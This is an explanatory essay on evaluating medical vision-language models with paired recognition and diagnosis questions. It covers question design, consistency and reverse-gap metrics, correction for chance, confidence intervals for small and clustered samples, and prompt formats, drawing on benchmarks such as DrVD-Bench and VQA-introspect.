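In *A reinforcement learning approach for VQA validation*, Fountoukidou and Sznitman (2023) studied which questions about macular oedema are worth asking. They wrote 15 yes/no questions about whether hard exudates, the fovea or the optic disc appear anywhere in the photograph or in a particular quarter of it. Recognising the optic disc is an easily overlooked prerequisite for grading, because the grading rule measures distance in disc diameters.

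They then simulated three models that each answer 70% of the questions correctly. One is right 95% of the time on questions relevant to the grade and does worse on the others. Another is right 95% of the time on the irrelevant questions, and the third makes its mistakes at random. Counting correct answers across all 15 questions would show no difference between them.

A questioner that follows the textbook first asks whether there are any exudates. If there are none, it stops. Otherwise it asks about their position. This order separated the three models much better than random questions, scoring 1.10 compared with 0.26 on a measure of how far apart their results were. The researchers also trained a questioner by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for reaching a grade in few questions. Its best version on this task scored 1.24. When the answers were correct, it needed an average of 4.3 questions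 per image, compared with 4.7 for the textbook order and 8.9 for random questions.

These models were invented, and real ones may not differ as clearly. The method also treats exudates in the same quarter as the fovea as lying within the macular region, which was correct for 96% of the images. It isn't a paired check because it doesn't include a question about the grade itself, although Fountoukidou and Sznitman suggest adding one.

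Few diagnoses follow such a simple rule, but some depend on a measurement, such as the width of the aorta on a chest X-ray. *CXReasonBench* divides these diagnoses into steps, including finding the anatomical regions and landmarks and taking the measurement, so a tester can ask about each step separately.

### Writing the questions

For most diagnoses, the tester will have to get the prerequisites from a clinician. One way is to go through an image together and ask about each feature, "If you had got this wrong, could you still have reached the diagnosis properly?" If the answer is no, the feature is a prerequisite. Published guidelines help too. *Interpreting Chest X-rays Like a Radiologist* (2025) combines guidelines with expert advice to define eight stages of reading, starting with a check that the X-ray is technically good enough.

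The tester then orders the prerequisites from modality to organ to lesion, much as *DrVD-Bench* (2025) does. Later ones are closer to the diagnosis, but they aren't always easier than the diagnosis itself. In *CheXpercept*, Choi, Yoon and colleagues (2026) found that most models could tell whether a chest X-ray showed a given abnormality but did much worse on its outline and features. A model that fails a hard question about a lesion's outline may still have recognised the lesion.

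Recognition questions should be about what is visible. *OphIn-500K* (2026), a collection of questions about eyes, has a useful rule that every question must be answerable by pointing to pixels. Modality is a property of the whole image, but a clinician can still point to evidence for it, such as the white ring of the skull on a CT. Choi and colleagues adjust the wording for diseases that an image alone can't establish. They ask whether an opacity is "visible", but for pneumonia they ask whether any finding "suggestive of" it is visible, because the diagnosis also depends on symptoms.

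A question's wording mustn't reveal the modality. Many existing questions do, including "What is abnormal in the CT scan?", which *Barriers in Integrating Medical Visual Question Answering into Radiology Workflows* (2025) gives as an example from public datasets. A model given this question doesn't need to recognise that the scan is a CT. Writing "this image" instead removes that clue, but the answer options may still contain others, such as "T2-bright lesion", which only makes sense for an MRI.

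The tester can catch such clues by asking every question without the image, and then rewrite those that models still answer better than chance. This check matters most for questions borrowed from exams. In *JMed48k* (2026), which uses Japanese licensing exams, 20 models answered 58.2% of the physicians' image questions correctly both with and without the images, compared with 20.0% of the nurses' questions.

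The form of the question also affects the score. "Is this an MRI?" is easy to score, but a model's tendency to say yes can inflate the result. An open question such as "What kind of scan is this?" doesn't suggest an answer, but the tester has to accept "radiograph" and "plain film" as well as "X-ray". A fixed list of options is a good compromise for modality, provided each option is correct equally often. For lesions, an open question is often better, because the model can use a list of possible lesions as a guide to what to look for.

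Multiple-choice questions can also be unreliable. Limanond, Suganuma and Okatani (2026), in *Medical-Checklist*, gave models an image and two captions that differed in one term, such as "plain x-ray" and "arteriography", and asked which caption was right. LLaVA-Med failed to answer "Caption A" or "Caption B" in 51.6% of the tests, so its accuracy covers only the rest. The wrong terms were random, which made many of the captions absurd. Limanond and colleagues argue that LLaVA-Med can't have worked out the answers from the text alone, because it scored only 54.25%, where guessing would score about 50%. But a stronger model might well spot an absurd caption without using the image.

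Comparing scores across different question forms is also risky. On imaging tasks in *The Value of System 1 Models in Medicine* (2026), models reached a median of 0.87 on multiple-choice questions, 0.74 on yes/no questions about findings and 0.71 on ordered grades, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The tasks also differed, and yes/no questions about text reached 0.99, so question form can't be the whole explanation. If the diagnosis question is open and the recognition question is yes/no, a gap between their scores may have little to do with recognition.

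Whichever form the tester chooses, each question is worth asking in two or three wordings. *Knowing or Guessing?* (2025) found that medical models often changed their answers when a question was reworded but kept the same meaning, so a single wrong answer might be due to the phrasing.

Labels need checking because a wrong label can make a correct answer count as a mistake. If a model names the modality correctly for 99% of images and 1% of the labels are wrong, about half of its apparent mistakes will be label errors. *KorMedMCQA-V* (2026) used four models to label the modality of 2,043 images from Korean medical exams. A clinician quickly checked the 89.2% on which the models agreed and examined the other 220 more closely. If a label is missing, leaving the question out, as *MedAD-R1* (2026) did, is safer than letting a model supply the label.

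Finally, the tester tries out the questions and drops those that nearly every model answers correctly. All three models that Salbas and Buyuktoka tested recognised every brain MRI as an MRI, so asking for the modality couldn't have singled out any suspect diagnoses. The trial should use different images from the real test, because otherwise the tester will keep some questions that the models got wrong only by chance. Questions that experts often get wrong should be dropped too. The experts in *MedBLINK* averaged 96.4% but scored only 81.8% on counting wisdom teeth, so a model's error on that task is weaker evidence of a basic failure.

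### A ladder for a chest CT

Suppose the image is a slice from a chest CT, and the right diagnosis is a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot blocking an artery in the lungs. Before the scan, the patient received an injection of contrast agent, which makes blood look bright on CT. The clot shows up as a dark gap in a bright artery. The diagnosis question is "What is the most likely diagnosis?", and the ladder might look like this:

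| Step | Good question | Bad question |
|---|---|---|
| Modality | Is this image an X-ray, a CT, an MRI or an ultrasound? | What does this chest CT show? |
| Contrast | Are the large blood vessels brighter than the muscles, or about the same? | Is this a CT pulmonary angiogram? |
| Organ | Which organs are the two large dark areas? | Which organ system does this image show? |
| Lesion | Are the arteries leading to the lungs evenly bright, or is part of one darker? | Is there a clot in a pulmonary artery? |
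| Position | On which side of the image is the darker part? | Is the lesion on the left or the right? |

The bad modality question names both the modality and the part of the body. A CT pulmonary angiogram is the scan doctors order when they suspect an embolism, so the bad contrast question hints at the diagnosis too. "Which organ system?" has several defensible answers, because the slice shows the heart and blood vessels as well as the lungs. The question about a clot rephrases the diagnosis question, so a model that had guessed "pulmonary embolism" would answer yes. "Left or right" is ambiguous because the patient's right lung normally appears on the left of the image.

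Some of the good questions are better tests of recognition than others. A clot can appear as a dark gap in a bright artery on a contrast MRI as well as on a CT, so a model that calls this image an MRI may still have read it properly. Calling it an ordinary X-ray would be worse, because an X-ray doesn't show the inside of these arteries. Recognising the contrast is a stronger prerequisite, since clots are hard to tell from blood on a CT without it. The most telling mistake would be to diagnose an embolism but describe the arteries as evenly bright, because evenly bright arteries would show no sign of a clot on this slice.

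The contrast question is deliberately worded in plain language. Bigverdi and colleagues asked models whether CT slices of the abdomen were contrast-enhanced. Experts were right 97.5% of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored exactly 50%, the same as if it had always given one answer. With a few worked examples in the prompt, it scored 84.1%. The model could evidently detect much of the difference in brightness, but it needed the examples to connect that difference with the question.

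## Scoring the pairs and allowing for chance

Once a model has answered both questions about every image, the tester counts how many images fall into each of the four outcomes. In an invented case, a tester shows a model 1,000 scans from 1,000 patients. Each question has four options, and each option is right equally often. The results are:

| | Modality right | Modality wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
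| Diagnosis right | 560 (a) | 40 (b) | 600 |
| Diagnosis wrong | 340 (c) | 60 (d) | 400 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

The 40 scans in cell b are the suspect ones, where the model named the right disease but the wrong modality. The tester can calculate several rates from the four counts:

| Measure | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Joint accuracy | a ÷ (a + b + c + d) | 56.0% |
| Consistency rate | a ÷ (a + b) | 93.3% |
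| Modality accuracy after a wrong diagnosis | c ÷ (c + d) | 85.0% |
| Reverse rate | a ÷ (a + c) | 62.2% |
| Diagnosis accuracy after a wrong modality | b ÷ (b + d) | 40.0% |

Joint accuracy is the share of all scans on which both answers are right. *CARETS* (2022), a test suite for visual question answering, uses the same measure for pairs of related questions and calls it comprehensive accuracy. The consistency rate is the share of correct diagnoses for which the modality is also right, or P(modality right | diagnosis right), where the bar means "given that". The reverse rate is P(diagnosis right | modality right). In the macular oedema study, C1 is a consistency rate and C2 is a strict kind of reverse rate.

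This model names the modality correctly on 90% of all the scans, so about 90% of its correct diagnoses would come with a correct modality even if its two answers were unrelated. Its consistency rate of 93.3% is only slightly higher. The tester should therefore compare the consistency rate with the modality accuracy after a wrong diagnosis, which is 85.0%, a gap of 8.3 percentage points. The corresponding gap for the reverse rate is 62.2% − 40.0%, or 22.2 points.

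Both gaps have the same numerator:

consistency gap = (ad − bc) ÷ [(a + b)(c + d)]

reverse gap = (ad − bc) ÷ [(a + c)(b + d)]

If the two answers are independent, ad equals bc apart from random variation, and both gaps are about zero. The reverse gap is larger here because wrong modalities are rarer than wrong diagnoses. It is also easier to interpret, because it means the model's diagnoses are 22 points less accurate on scans whose modality it gets wrong.

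A gap could appear even if the model doesn't use the modality to reach the diagnosis. Blurred scans, for example, make both questions harder, which alone could produce a gap. A gap near zero is more informative, because it means the model diagnoses about equally well whether or not it can name the modality.

Gandhi, Gul and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Compositional Consistency for Video Question Answering*, calculated reverse gaps for three models that answer questions about videos. They broke complex questions down into simpler ones, such as whether a person is touching something. Overall, the models' accuracy on the complex questions was 24 to 28 points lower when they got at least one of the simpler questions wrong. But on questions about whether two things were the same, one model, HCRN, scored 47.7% after answering all the simpler questions correctly and 51.7% after a mistake. These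 were yes/no questions, so it was probably guessing.

Their results also show why a tester should split the table by the right answer when the diagnosis question is yes/no. On questions about whether exactly one of two things was true, a model called HME had a reverse rate of 78.9% overall, but only 1.4% when the right answer was yes. The overall rate hid the model's tendency to answer no.

### The ripe banana

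Selvaraju and colleagues, who introduced the four outcomes, begin with the example of a model that correctly says a banana is ripe enough to eat but then describes it as mostly green. Their 2020 study measures how often models give such inconsistent answers.

They distinguish perception questions, which a person can answer just by recognising what is in the picture, from reasoning questions, which also require logic or background knowledge. To find reasoning questions, they started with VQA, a large collection of questions about everyday photographs. They wrote rules to remove likely perception questions, such as those beginning "How many", which left 18% of the collection. Crowd workers then checked these questions, and the researchers dropped those whose answers the workers disagreed about, leaving about 13% of the original collection.

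Three workers then wrote sub-questions for each reasoning question, asking the perception questions they thought were necessary to answer it. One sub-question for "Is the airplane taking off or landing?" was "Are the wheels out?" Of the 540 workers who passed a qualifying test, the researchers had kept the 144 who wrote the best sub-questions in a trial. The finished dataset, VQA-introspect, has about 238,000 sub-questions, an average of 3.1 for each reasoning question.

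To test whether the sub-questions captured enough of what the photograph showed, the researchers gave workers the sub-questions and their answers without the photograph. At least two out of three workers answered the reasoning question correctly in 89.3% of cases, compared with 52% when they had neither the sub-questions nor the photograph. So the sub-questions and their answers contain most of the visual information a person needs.

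This test shows that the sub-questions are sufficient, but not that they are necessary. Selvaraju and colleagues decided that necessity was too hard to check, because workers would have to think of every possible way to answer the main question. This affects how they read the four cells:

| Outcome | How Selvaraju and colleagues read it |
|---|---|
| Both right | Consistent with good reasoning, though not proof of it |
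| Main question only | Probably luck or a spurious cue, possibly other evidence in the picture |
| Sub-question only | A clear failure of reasoning |
| Neither | The failure of perception may explain the wrong main answer |

The interpretation of "sub-question only" is too strong, because the workers had all the sub-questions for a photograph together, whereas each pair contains just one. A model that gets that one right may have got another wrong, and so may have lacked information it needed.

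### How much agreement to expect from unrelated answers

Selvaraju and colleagues tested Pythia, a leading model from 2018. The figures are percentages of all pairs:

| | Sub-question right | Sub-question wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Main question right | 50.05 | 19.73 |
| Main question wrong | 17.40 | 12.83 |

The consistency rate is 50.05 ÷ (50.05 + 19.73), or 71.7%. After a wrong main answer, Pythia still got 17.40 ÷ (17.40 + 12.83), or 57.6%, of the sub-questions right, which is 14 points lower.

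Another way to measure the connection is to compare Pythia's results with what independent answers would give. Pythia got the main question right in 69.78% of pairs and the sub-question right in 67.45%. If the two were unrelated, both would be right in 0.6978 × 0.6745, or 47.1%, of pairs. The actual figure is only three points higher. The "main question only" cell would hold 22.7% of pairs, compared with the actual 19.73%. Pythia's answers were therefore only weakly connected, and most of the mismatches are what two unrelated skills of this accuracy would produce.

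The denominator matters when comparing studies. Selvaraju and colleagues describe Pythia as inconsistent in 28.27% of cases, counting only pairs with a right main answer. These inconsistent pairs make up 19.73% of all pairs. Tascon-Morales and colleagues, in their work on logical implications, divide the number of contradictions by that of all implied pairs, whether or not the main answer was right. Dividing by all pairs would raise Pythia's consistency from 71.7% to 80.3%.

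Selvaraju and colleagues also tried to make Pythia more consistent. Their method, SQuINT, trains the model to give weight to the same regions of the picture for a reasoning question as for its sub-questions. Dharur, Tendulkar and colleagues (2020), in *SOrT-ing VQA Models*, developed an alternative that compares the internal signals behind the answers. It trains the model to make the signals for a reasoning question more like those for its sub-questions than those for irrelevant questions. Both methods raised the consistency rate, but the gap became smaller:

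| Model | Consistency rate | Sub-question accuracy after a wrong main answer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, in the SQuINT study | 71.7% | 57.6% | 14.2 points |
| Pythia with SQuINT | 76.8% | 64.8% | 12.1 points |
| Pythia, in the SOrT study | 71.8% | 58.1% | 13.7 points |
| Pythia with SOrT | 78.4% | 67.1% | 11.3 points |

The training made Pythia better at sub-questions in general, including those whose main question it got wrong, so the improvement isn't evidence that the model relies more on what it recognises. Selvaraju and colleagues also calculated consistency on a balanced set of sub-questions, to rule out gains from exploiting common answers. On this set, SQuINT raised consistency only from 75.67% to 75.76%.

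A model can even be fairly consistent without using the image. Hudson and Manning had measured consistency on everyday photographs a year earlier, in *GQA* (2019). When a model answered a question correctly, they checked its answers to other questions whose answers followed logically from the first. For example, a model that identifies an apple as red should not then call it green. People scored 98.4% and the best model 81.6%. A model that received only the questions scored 68.7%. Hudson and Manning argue that consistency is harder than accuracy to achieve by educated guessing, but a tester still needs the score without images to interpret the score with them.

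### How many right diagnoses are lucky

In the invented case, the model correctly diagnosed 40 of the 100 scans whose modality it got wrong. If it had guessed among the four options on all 100, it would have been right about 25 times. About 15 of the 40 suspect diagnoses need another explanation, such as a shortcut or a sound reading of a scan whose modality the model couldn't name.

A simple way to estimate the luck among all 600 correct diagnoses is to assume that the model either knows the answer or guesses blindly among the four options. A blind guess is wrong three times out of four, so 400 wrong diagnoses imply about 533 guesses, of which 133 were right by luck. In general,

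lucky answers = wrong answers ÷ (number of options − 1)

The tester can do the same calculation separately for the scans whose modality the model got right and wrong:

| Modality answer | Right diagnoses | Wrong diagnoses | Estimated lucky diagnoses | Lucky share of right diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 560 | 340 | 113 | 20% |
| Wrong | 40 | 60 | 20 | 50% |
| All | 600 | 400 | 133 | 22% |

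A suspect diagnosis is two and a half times as likely to be lucky as one that comes with the right modality. But 113 of the 133 lucky diagnoses come with the right modality, so the paired check doesn't flag them. Even if every diagnosis in the suspect cell were lucky, the check would find only 40 of the 133. It misses most of them because the model recognises the modality of most scans on which it guesses the disease. A recognition question about the lesion would probably catch more of the guesses, because a model that can't find the lesion is more likely to be guessing.

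In the table, luck accounts for 20 of the suspect diagnoses, compared with 25 in the earlier calculation, which assumed that the model guessed on all 100 scans. Under the know-or-guess assumption, its 60 wrong answers imply only 80 guesses, so it knew the other 20 diagnoses. "Knew" here means only that the answer was not a blind guess. A model that picks the longest option, or answers from the patient's history, would count as knowing.

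Examiners have long used the same arithmetic to mark multiple-choice exams. *Effects of Test Length and Scoring Methods*, a simulation study of medical exams, describes a rule that gives one point for a right answer and deducts 1 ÷ (n − 1) points for a wrong one, where n is the number of options. In the invented case, this gives 600 − 400 ÷ 3, or 467 points, which is the number of diagnoses the model is supposed to have known. *MuseBench* (2026), a benchmark about audiovisual art, expresses the correction as a rate:

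chance-adjusted accuracy = (accuracy − 1/n) ÷ (1 − 1/n)

For the diagnoses this is (0.60 − 0.25) ÷ 0.75, or 46.7%, and for the modality it is 86.7%. The correction is useful when one question has four options and the other has two, because a score of 60% is 35 percentage points above chance with four options but only 10 above it with two. *Disentangling Visual and Factual Correctness in LVLMs' Visualization Literacy* (2026) applies a similar correction to multimodal models that read charts.

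The assumption behind these formulas is crude. According to *Scoring Single-Response Multiple-Choice Items*, a review of scoring methods, critics have objected since 1920 that it ignores partial knowledge and treats every wrong answer as a guess. Both objections apply to models. A model that can always rule out two of the three wrong options, and then guesses between the remaining two, is right half the time, so 400 wrong diagnoses would imply 400 lucky ones instead of 133. A model that consistently mistakes one disease for another gives wrong answers without guessing, so the true number of lucky diagnoses could be well below 133. The estimate is enough to show that a suspect cell of 40 may be only part of the problem, but it is too rough to measure the problem's size.

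### Setting the chance level

A model can also beat random guessing by habitually choosing one position. In a test from *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), models had to pick the odd one out of three objects, and the right answer was in one position 39% of the time. Several small models chose the same position nearly every time and scored exactly what that habit would produce. A tester can avoid this by placing the right answer in each position equally often.

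Luck affects the recognition question too. With four options, a model that can't recognise the modality names it correctly a quarter of the time by guessing. By the know-or-guess formula, the 100 wrong modality answers in the invented case imply another 33 lucky guesses, which the table counts as recognition. With a yes/no question, lucky guesses would hide half of the failures.

One solution is to ask several linked questions and give credit only if all the answers are right. ProbMed's adversarial pairs, which match a true yes/no question with a false counterpart, reduce the chance of guessing correctly from 50% to 25%. *Human Cognitive Benchmarks Reveal Foundational Visual Gaps in MLLMs* (2025) replaces a five-option question with five yes/no questions, one for each option. A model that guesses each answer at random gets all five right about 3% of the time, compared with 20% for the original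 question.

The 3% figure is based on treating each guess as a separate coin toss. A model might instead always answer yes to one option, such as "CT", and no to the rest. It would then be right whenever the scan was a CT, which is 20% of the time if the five modalities are equally common. The tester can detect this pattern by calculating the score for each modality separately.

### When nearly every recognition answer is right

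Suppose the model in the invented case had named the modality correctly on 99% of the 1,000 scans. That would leave only 10 scans for measuring how well the model diagnoses when it fails to recognise the scan. This is a ceiling effect, because the recognition question is so easy that the model hardly ever gets it wrong. The medical model HuaTuoGPT-Vision-34B comes close to this on ultrasound images in *DrVD-Bench*. It scored 98% on modality but only 65% on the part of the body, so the part of the body would make a much more useful recognition question.

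If the model diagnosed 4 of the 10 scans correctly, its accuracy on them would be 40%, the same as before. But a result based on 10 scans is very uncertain. Researchers usually express this with a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate in 95% of repeated tests. A good method for small numbers is the Wilson interval. For k right answers out of n, its two ends are

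[k + z²/2 ± z√(k(n − k)/n + z²/4)] ÷ (n + z²), with z = 1.96

For 4 out of 10, this gives 17% to 69%, so the true rate could be the 25% expected from guessing or higher than the model's accuracy on all the scans. For 40 out of 100, the interval is 31% to 50%, which rules out guessing as the whole explanation. At 99% modality accuracy, the tester would need 10,000 scans to get 100 where the model misidentifies the modality.

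Many evaluations use a simpler formula based on the normal distribution, p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the observed rate. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested it on simulated evaluations and found that its intervals were too narrow when there were few questions. Even with 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. The formula also fails when the observed rate is 0% or 100%, because the interval then has no width and wrongly implies certainty. If the model got none of the 10 diagnoses right, the formula would give an interval of 0% to 0%, while the Wilson interval would run from 0% to 28%.

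The gaps need intervals too. A tester could use the method Bowyer and colleagues recommend for measures calculated from a two-by-two table. The tester adds 1 to each of the four counts and has a computer draw thousands of plausible sets of proportions from the matching Dirichlet distribution, a standard way of representing uncertainty about proportions. The computer calculates the gap for each set, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval. In the original invented case, the reverse gap of 22 points has an interval of about 12 to 32 points. With only 10 wrong modalities, 4 of them on correctly diagnosed scans, the gap is 20 points but the interval runs from about −9 to 44.

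A very easy recognition question also guarantees a high consistency rate. The rate is lowest when every wrong modality falls on a correctly diagnosed scan, so

consistency rate ≥ 1 − (modality error rate ÷ diagnosis accuracy)

With 99% modality accuracy and 60% diagnosis accuracy, the share of correct diagnoses that also have the correct modality can't be lower than 1 − 0.01 ÷ 0.60, or 98.3%. A developer could report this as near-perfect consistency even if every diagnosis came from a guess or a shortcut.

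Correcting for chance agreement doesn't solve the problem. Cohen's kappa is a common measure of how far two sets of answers agree beyond what chance would produce. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, used it to find out whether people and image classifiers make mistakes on the same pictures. A tester can apply it to one model's answers to two questions:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

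The two answers about a scan agree if both are right or both are wrong. In the original invented case, they agree on 62% of the scans. If they were independent, they would agree on 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1, or 58%. Kappa is therefore (0.62 − 0.58) ÷ (1 − 0.58), or about 0.10, where 0 means independence and 1 means complete agreement.

With 99% modality accuracy, kappa couldn't be higher than 0.03, however much the model's diagnoses depended on recognising the scan. Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025) prove in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* that kappa is zero if exactly one of the two accuracies is 100%, and undefined if both are. They also found that kappa's 95% confidence interval can be about 0.2 wide even with 400 images. So when the recognition question is easy, neither a low kappa nor a high consistency rate is evidence of whether the model's right diagnoses were accidental.

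Small numbers can be a problem even without a ceiling. *Do You See Me* (Kanade and Ganu, 2025) paired reasoning and perception questions on 150 pictures from IQ tests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, by now an old model, got 41% of the reasoning questions right, and 29% of those correct answers came with a perception error. That is about 18 out of 61, with a Wilson interval of roughly 20% to 42%, so the rate is clearly above zero but imprecise.

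### Many scans from few patients

All these intervals assume that the images are independent. Medical collections often break this assumption because they include several slices from one scan or several scans of one patient. A model that mistakes one slice of a brain MRI for a CT will probably make the same mistake on the next slice, so the second mistake adds little new information.

Suppose the 1,000 images in the invented case were ten slices from each of 100 patients. At the extreme, the model would give the same answers for every slice from a patient. The 100 slices with a wrong modality would then come from 10 patients, and the 40 correct diagnoses among them from 4 of those patients. The tester would effectively have 4 out of 10, with an interval of 17% to 69%, rather than 40 out of 100.

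Real cases usually lie somewhere between this and full independence. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors, which take account of how similar the results are within each group. The standard error measures how much a score would vary between repeated tests. If SE is the ordinary standard error, n the number of questions, s̄ the average score and s(i,c) the score on question i in group c,

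clustered SE = √[SE² + (1/n²) Σ (s(i,c) − s̄)(s(j,c) − s̄)]

where the sum covers every ordered pair of different questions i and j from the same group. If a model tends to get all the questions in a group right or all of them wrong, these products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. Miller found that it tripled on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage.

If every patient has m slices and the correlation between results on two slices from the same patient is r, the standard error grows by a factor of about √(1 + (m − 1)r). With ten slices per patient and a correlation of 0.5, that factor is 2.3, so the 1,000 slices would give about the same precision as 180 independent ones.

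Asking several recognition questions about one image has the same effect. In VQA-introspect, each main question belongs to several pairs, so one lucky answer can be counted three or four times in the "main question only" cell. Selvaraju and colleagues report that when Pythia got the main question right, it got all of its sub-questions wrong 9.02% of the time. If each main question had three sub-questions and the mistakes were independent, the figure would be about 2% (0.2827³). Some main questions have fewer sub-questions, which accounts for part of the difference, but the mistakes probably also cluster on particular pictures.

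The tester should decide in advance whether one wrong recognition answer is enough to make a diagnosis suspect. Suppose a model answers each of three recognition questions correctly 90% of the time, and its mistakes are independent. It would get at least one wrong on 27% of images (1 − 0.9³) but all three wrong on only 0.1%. A tester who chose the rule after seeing the results could make the same model look error-prone or almost flawless.

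Clustered standard errors don't work well with few patients. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, intervals based on them were still too narrow when there was little data, and only a Bayesian method that modelled the groups directly was reliable. The simplest remedy is to use one image per patient. If that leaves too few images, the tester can keep the extra ones but should report the numbers of both patients and images.

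## Asking the questions separately, together or in turn

The number of mismatches a paired check finds depends partly on how the tester asks the questions. The tester can ask them in separate sessions, together in one prompt, or in turn as a conversation.

In separate sessions, the model receives the stroke patient's MRI twice, once with the diagnosis question and once with the modality question. If it answers "ischaemic stroke" in one and "CT" in the other, neither answer can have influenced the other, because neither session includes the other's question or answer. Any connection between its answers over many scans then comes from the images or the model itself, and the gaps in the scoring tables are meant to measure that connection.

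In a joint prompt, the model reads both questions before it answers either. The modality question may lead it to check the scan type, which could improve the diagnosis. But one question can give away the answer to the other. If a diagnosis option mentions restricted diffusion, which only MRI can show, the model can answer "MRI" without recognising the scan. A joint prompt therefore measures how well the model can give consistent answers using the image and all of the text, so it may hide mismatches that separate sessions would reveal.

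In a conversation, the model's earlier answers remain part of its input. Suppose it first calls the MRI a CT. That mistake could lead it to read the bright patch as fresh blood and diagnose a bleed. The scan would then move from the "diagnosis only" cell to "neither", and the consistency rate would rise although the model is no better at recognising scans. If it still answers "ischaemic stroke", the diagnosis conflicts with what it has just written, which is more worrying than the same mismatch across two sessions.

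*Better Eyes, Better Thoughts* (2026) describes a similar process within a single answer. A medical model that reasons step by step first describes the image, and its later reasoning may rely more on that description than on the image itself. An early mistake in the description can carry through to the diagnosis.

A tester can also use this effect to check whether the model's diagnosis depends on the scan type. The tester would tell the model that the stroke patient's MRI is a CT, and see whether the diagnosis changes from a clot to a bleed.

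### Five models in three formats

*DrVD-Bench*, which researchers at Tsinghua University published in 2025, compares the three formats directly. Its questions have five levels: image quality, basic information such as modality and body part, anatomy, lesions, and diagnosis. The researchers tested 19 models on CT, MRI, X-ray, ultrasound and microscope images. For 487 of the images they wrote linked questions running from modality to diagnosis, and they report results for five models in all three formats. Each cell gives the accuracy in per cent when they asked the questions separately, in turn and together:

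| Model | Modality | Organ | Lesion | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99 / 99 / 99 | 58 / 55 / 65 | 45 / 45 / 54 | 40 / 40 / 41 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 99 / 99 / 99 | 53 / 52 / 70 | 38 / 36 / 51 | 33 / 30 / 38 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100 / 92 / 99 | 62 / 47 / 76 | 51 / 38 / 61 | 48 / 35 / 55 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 99 / 85 / 99 | 57 / 57 / 68 | 44 / 47 / 47 | 36 / 37 / 38 |
| Grok-3 | 99 / 99 / 99 | 56 / 37 / 62 | 38 / 20 / 46 | 33 / 18 / 35 |

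Even these models, from late 2024 and early 2025, named the modality correctly 99% to 100% of the time in separate sessions, so the modality question could flag only about five of the 487 images.

Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on diagnosis was 48% with the questions asked separately, 35% in turn and 55% together. The researchers conclude that models do best when they get all the questions at once, and that when the questions come in turn, models lose track of the conversation and carry earlier mistakes forward.

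The advantage of the joint format may be even larger than it looks. The joint prompt has eight options for the lesion and the diagnosis, compared with four in the separate sessions, so guessing scores 12.5% instead of 25%. After correction for chance, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on diagnosis rises from 31% to 49%. (This assumes that the extra options are as plausible as the others.)

But some of this advantage probably comes from the text. All five models did better on the organ question in the joint format, by 6 to 17 percentage points. The only question before it was about the modality, which they hardly ever got wrong, so the improvement probably came from text later in the prompt. In the benchmark's sample conversation, the organ options are liver, pancreas, spleen and kidney, and the lesion options include hepatic steatosis, pancreatic pseudocyst and splenic infarct. A model given both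 lists at once could rule out the kidney without using the image. The researchers added the extra options because they knew the prompt could leak information, but these don't stop a model from using the lesion list to narrow down the organ.

Their explanation for the poor results in conversations, that earlier mistakes carry forward, fits the figures less well. Modality is the first question, so no mistake precedes it, yet accuracy on it fell from 100% to 92% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 99% to 85% for Qwen2.5-VL-72B. Grok-3 also had almost no mistakes to carry forward, since it still got the modality right 99% of the time, but its accuracy on the next question, the body part, fell from 87% to 59%.

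Differences in the instructions may explain part of the drop in conversations. The prompt for separate questions describes an educational exercise, wording the researchers chose because some models refuse clinical questions. The prompt for conversations instead describes the model as an expert medical AI. The benchmark counts a reply with no recognisable choice as wrong, so refusals or badly formatted replies could account for some of the drop. GPT-4o scored 40% on diagnosis both separately and in turn, so conversations don't lower every model's diagnosis score.

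### "Overdiagnosis without understanding"

Another part of *DrVD-Bench* seems to show models diagnosing diseases whose signs they can't recognise. Averaged over all types of image, 12 of the 19 models scored higher on diagnosis than on lesion questions. The researchers call this "overdiagnosis without understanding". They suspect it comes from the training data, which mostly gives a final diagnosis without describing the lesion.

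Their most striking example comes from a lesion erasure test on CT. The model gets two versions of a scan side by side, the original and a copy from which the researchers have digitally removed a lesion, and has to say what kind of lesion is missing. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 did worse than chance on this test but much better than chance on CT diagnosis. The results for X-ray and ultrasound look different:

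| | Lesion recognition | Lesion erasure | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| CT: Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39% | 16% | 71% |
| CT: o3 | 37% | 19% | 52% |
| CT: random guessing | 25% | 26% | 24% |
| X-ray: Gemini 2.5 Pro | 57% | 48% | 25% |
| X-ray: o3 | 41% | 25% | 24% |
| X-ray: random guessing | 28% | 22% | 21% |
| Ultrasound: Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58% | 59% | 51% |
| Ultrasound: o3 | 36% | 36% | 48% |
| Ultrasound: random guessing | 23% | 20% | 20% |

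On X-rays, Gemini 2.5 Pro was good at identifying the missing lesion but did hardly better than chance on the diagnosis, the reverse of its results on CT. Its 16% on CT erasure is also odd, because a model that couldn't detect the difference between the two scans should score about 25%. A score this low suggests that it repeatedly made the same kind of mistake, perhaps naming a lesion that was still there.

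A bigger problem is that each image in this part of the benchmark comes with only one question. The CT results come from 95 images for lesion recognition, 100 for erasure and 90 for diagnosis. If the diagnosis images mostly showed large tumours and the lesion images small nodules, a good radiologist could also score higher on diagnosis. The claim is based on averages over different images, so it doesn't show that any model diagnosed an image correctly but missed the lesion in the same image.

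The 487 images with linked questions are better suited to this, and their average results are reversed, with all five models scoring higher on lesions than on diagnoses in all three formats.

These averages don't refute the claim either. In separate sessions, Gemini 2.5 Pro got 48% of the diagnoses and 51% of the lesions right. It might have recognised the lesion in every image it diagnosed correctly, or in almost none of them. If the two answers were unrelated, it would have misidentified the lesion in 49% of the images it diagnosed correctly.

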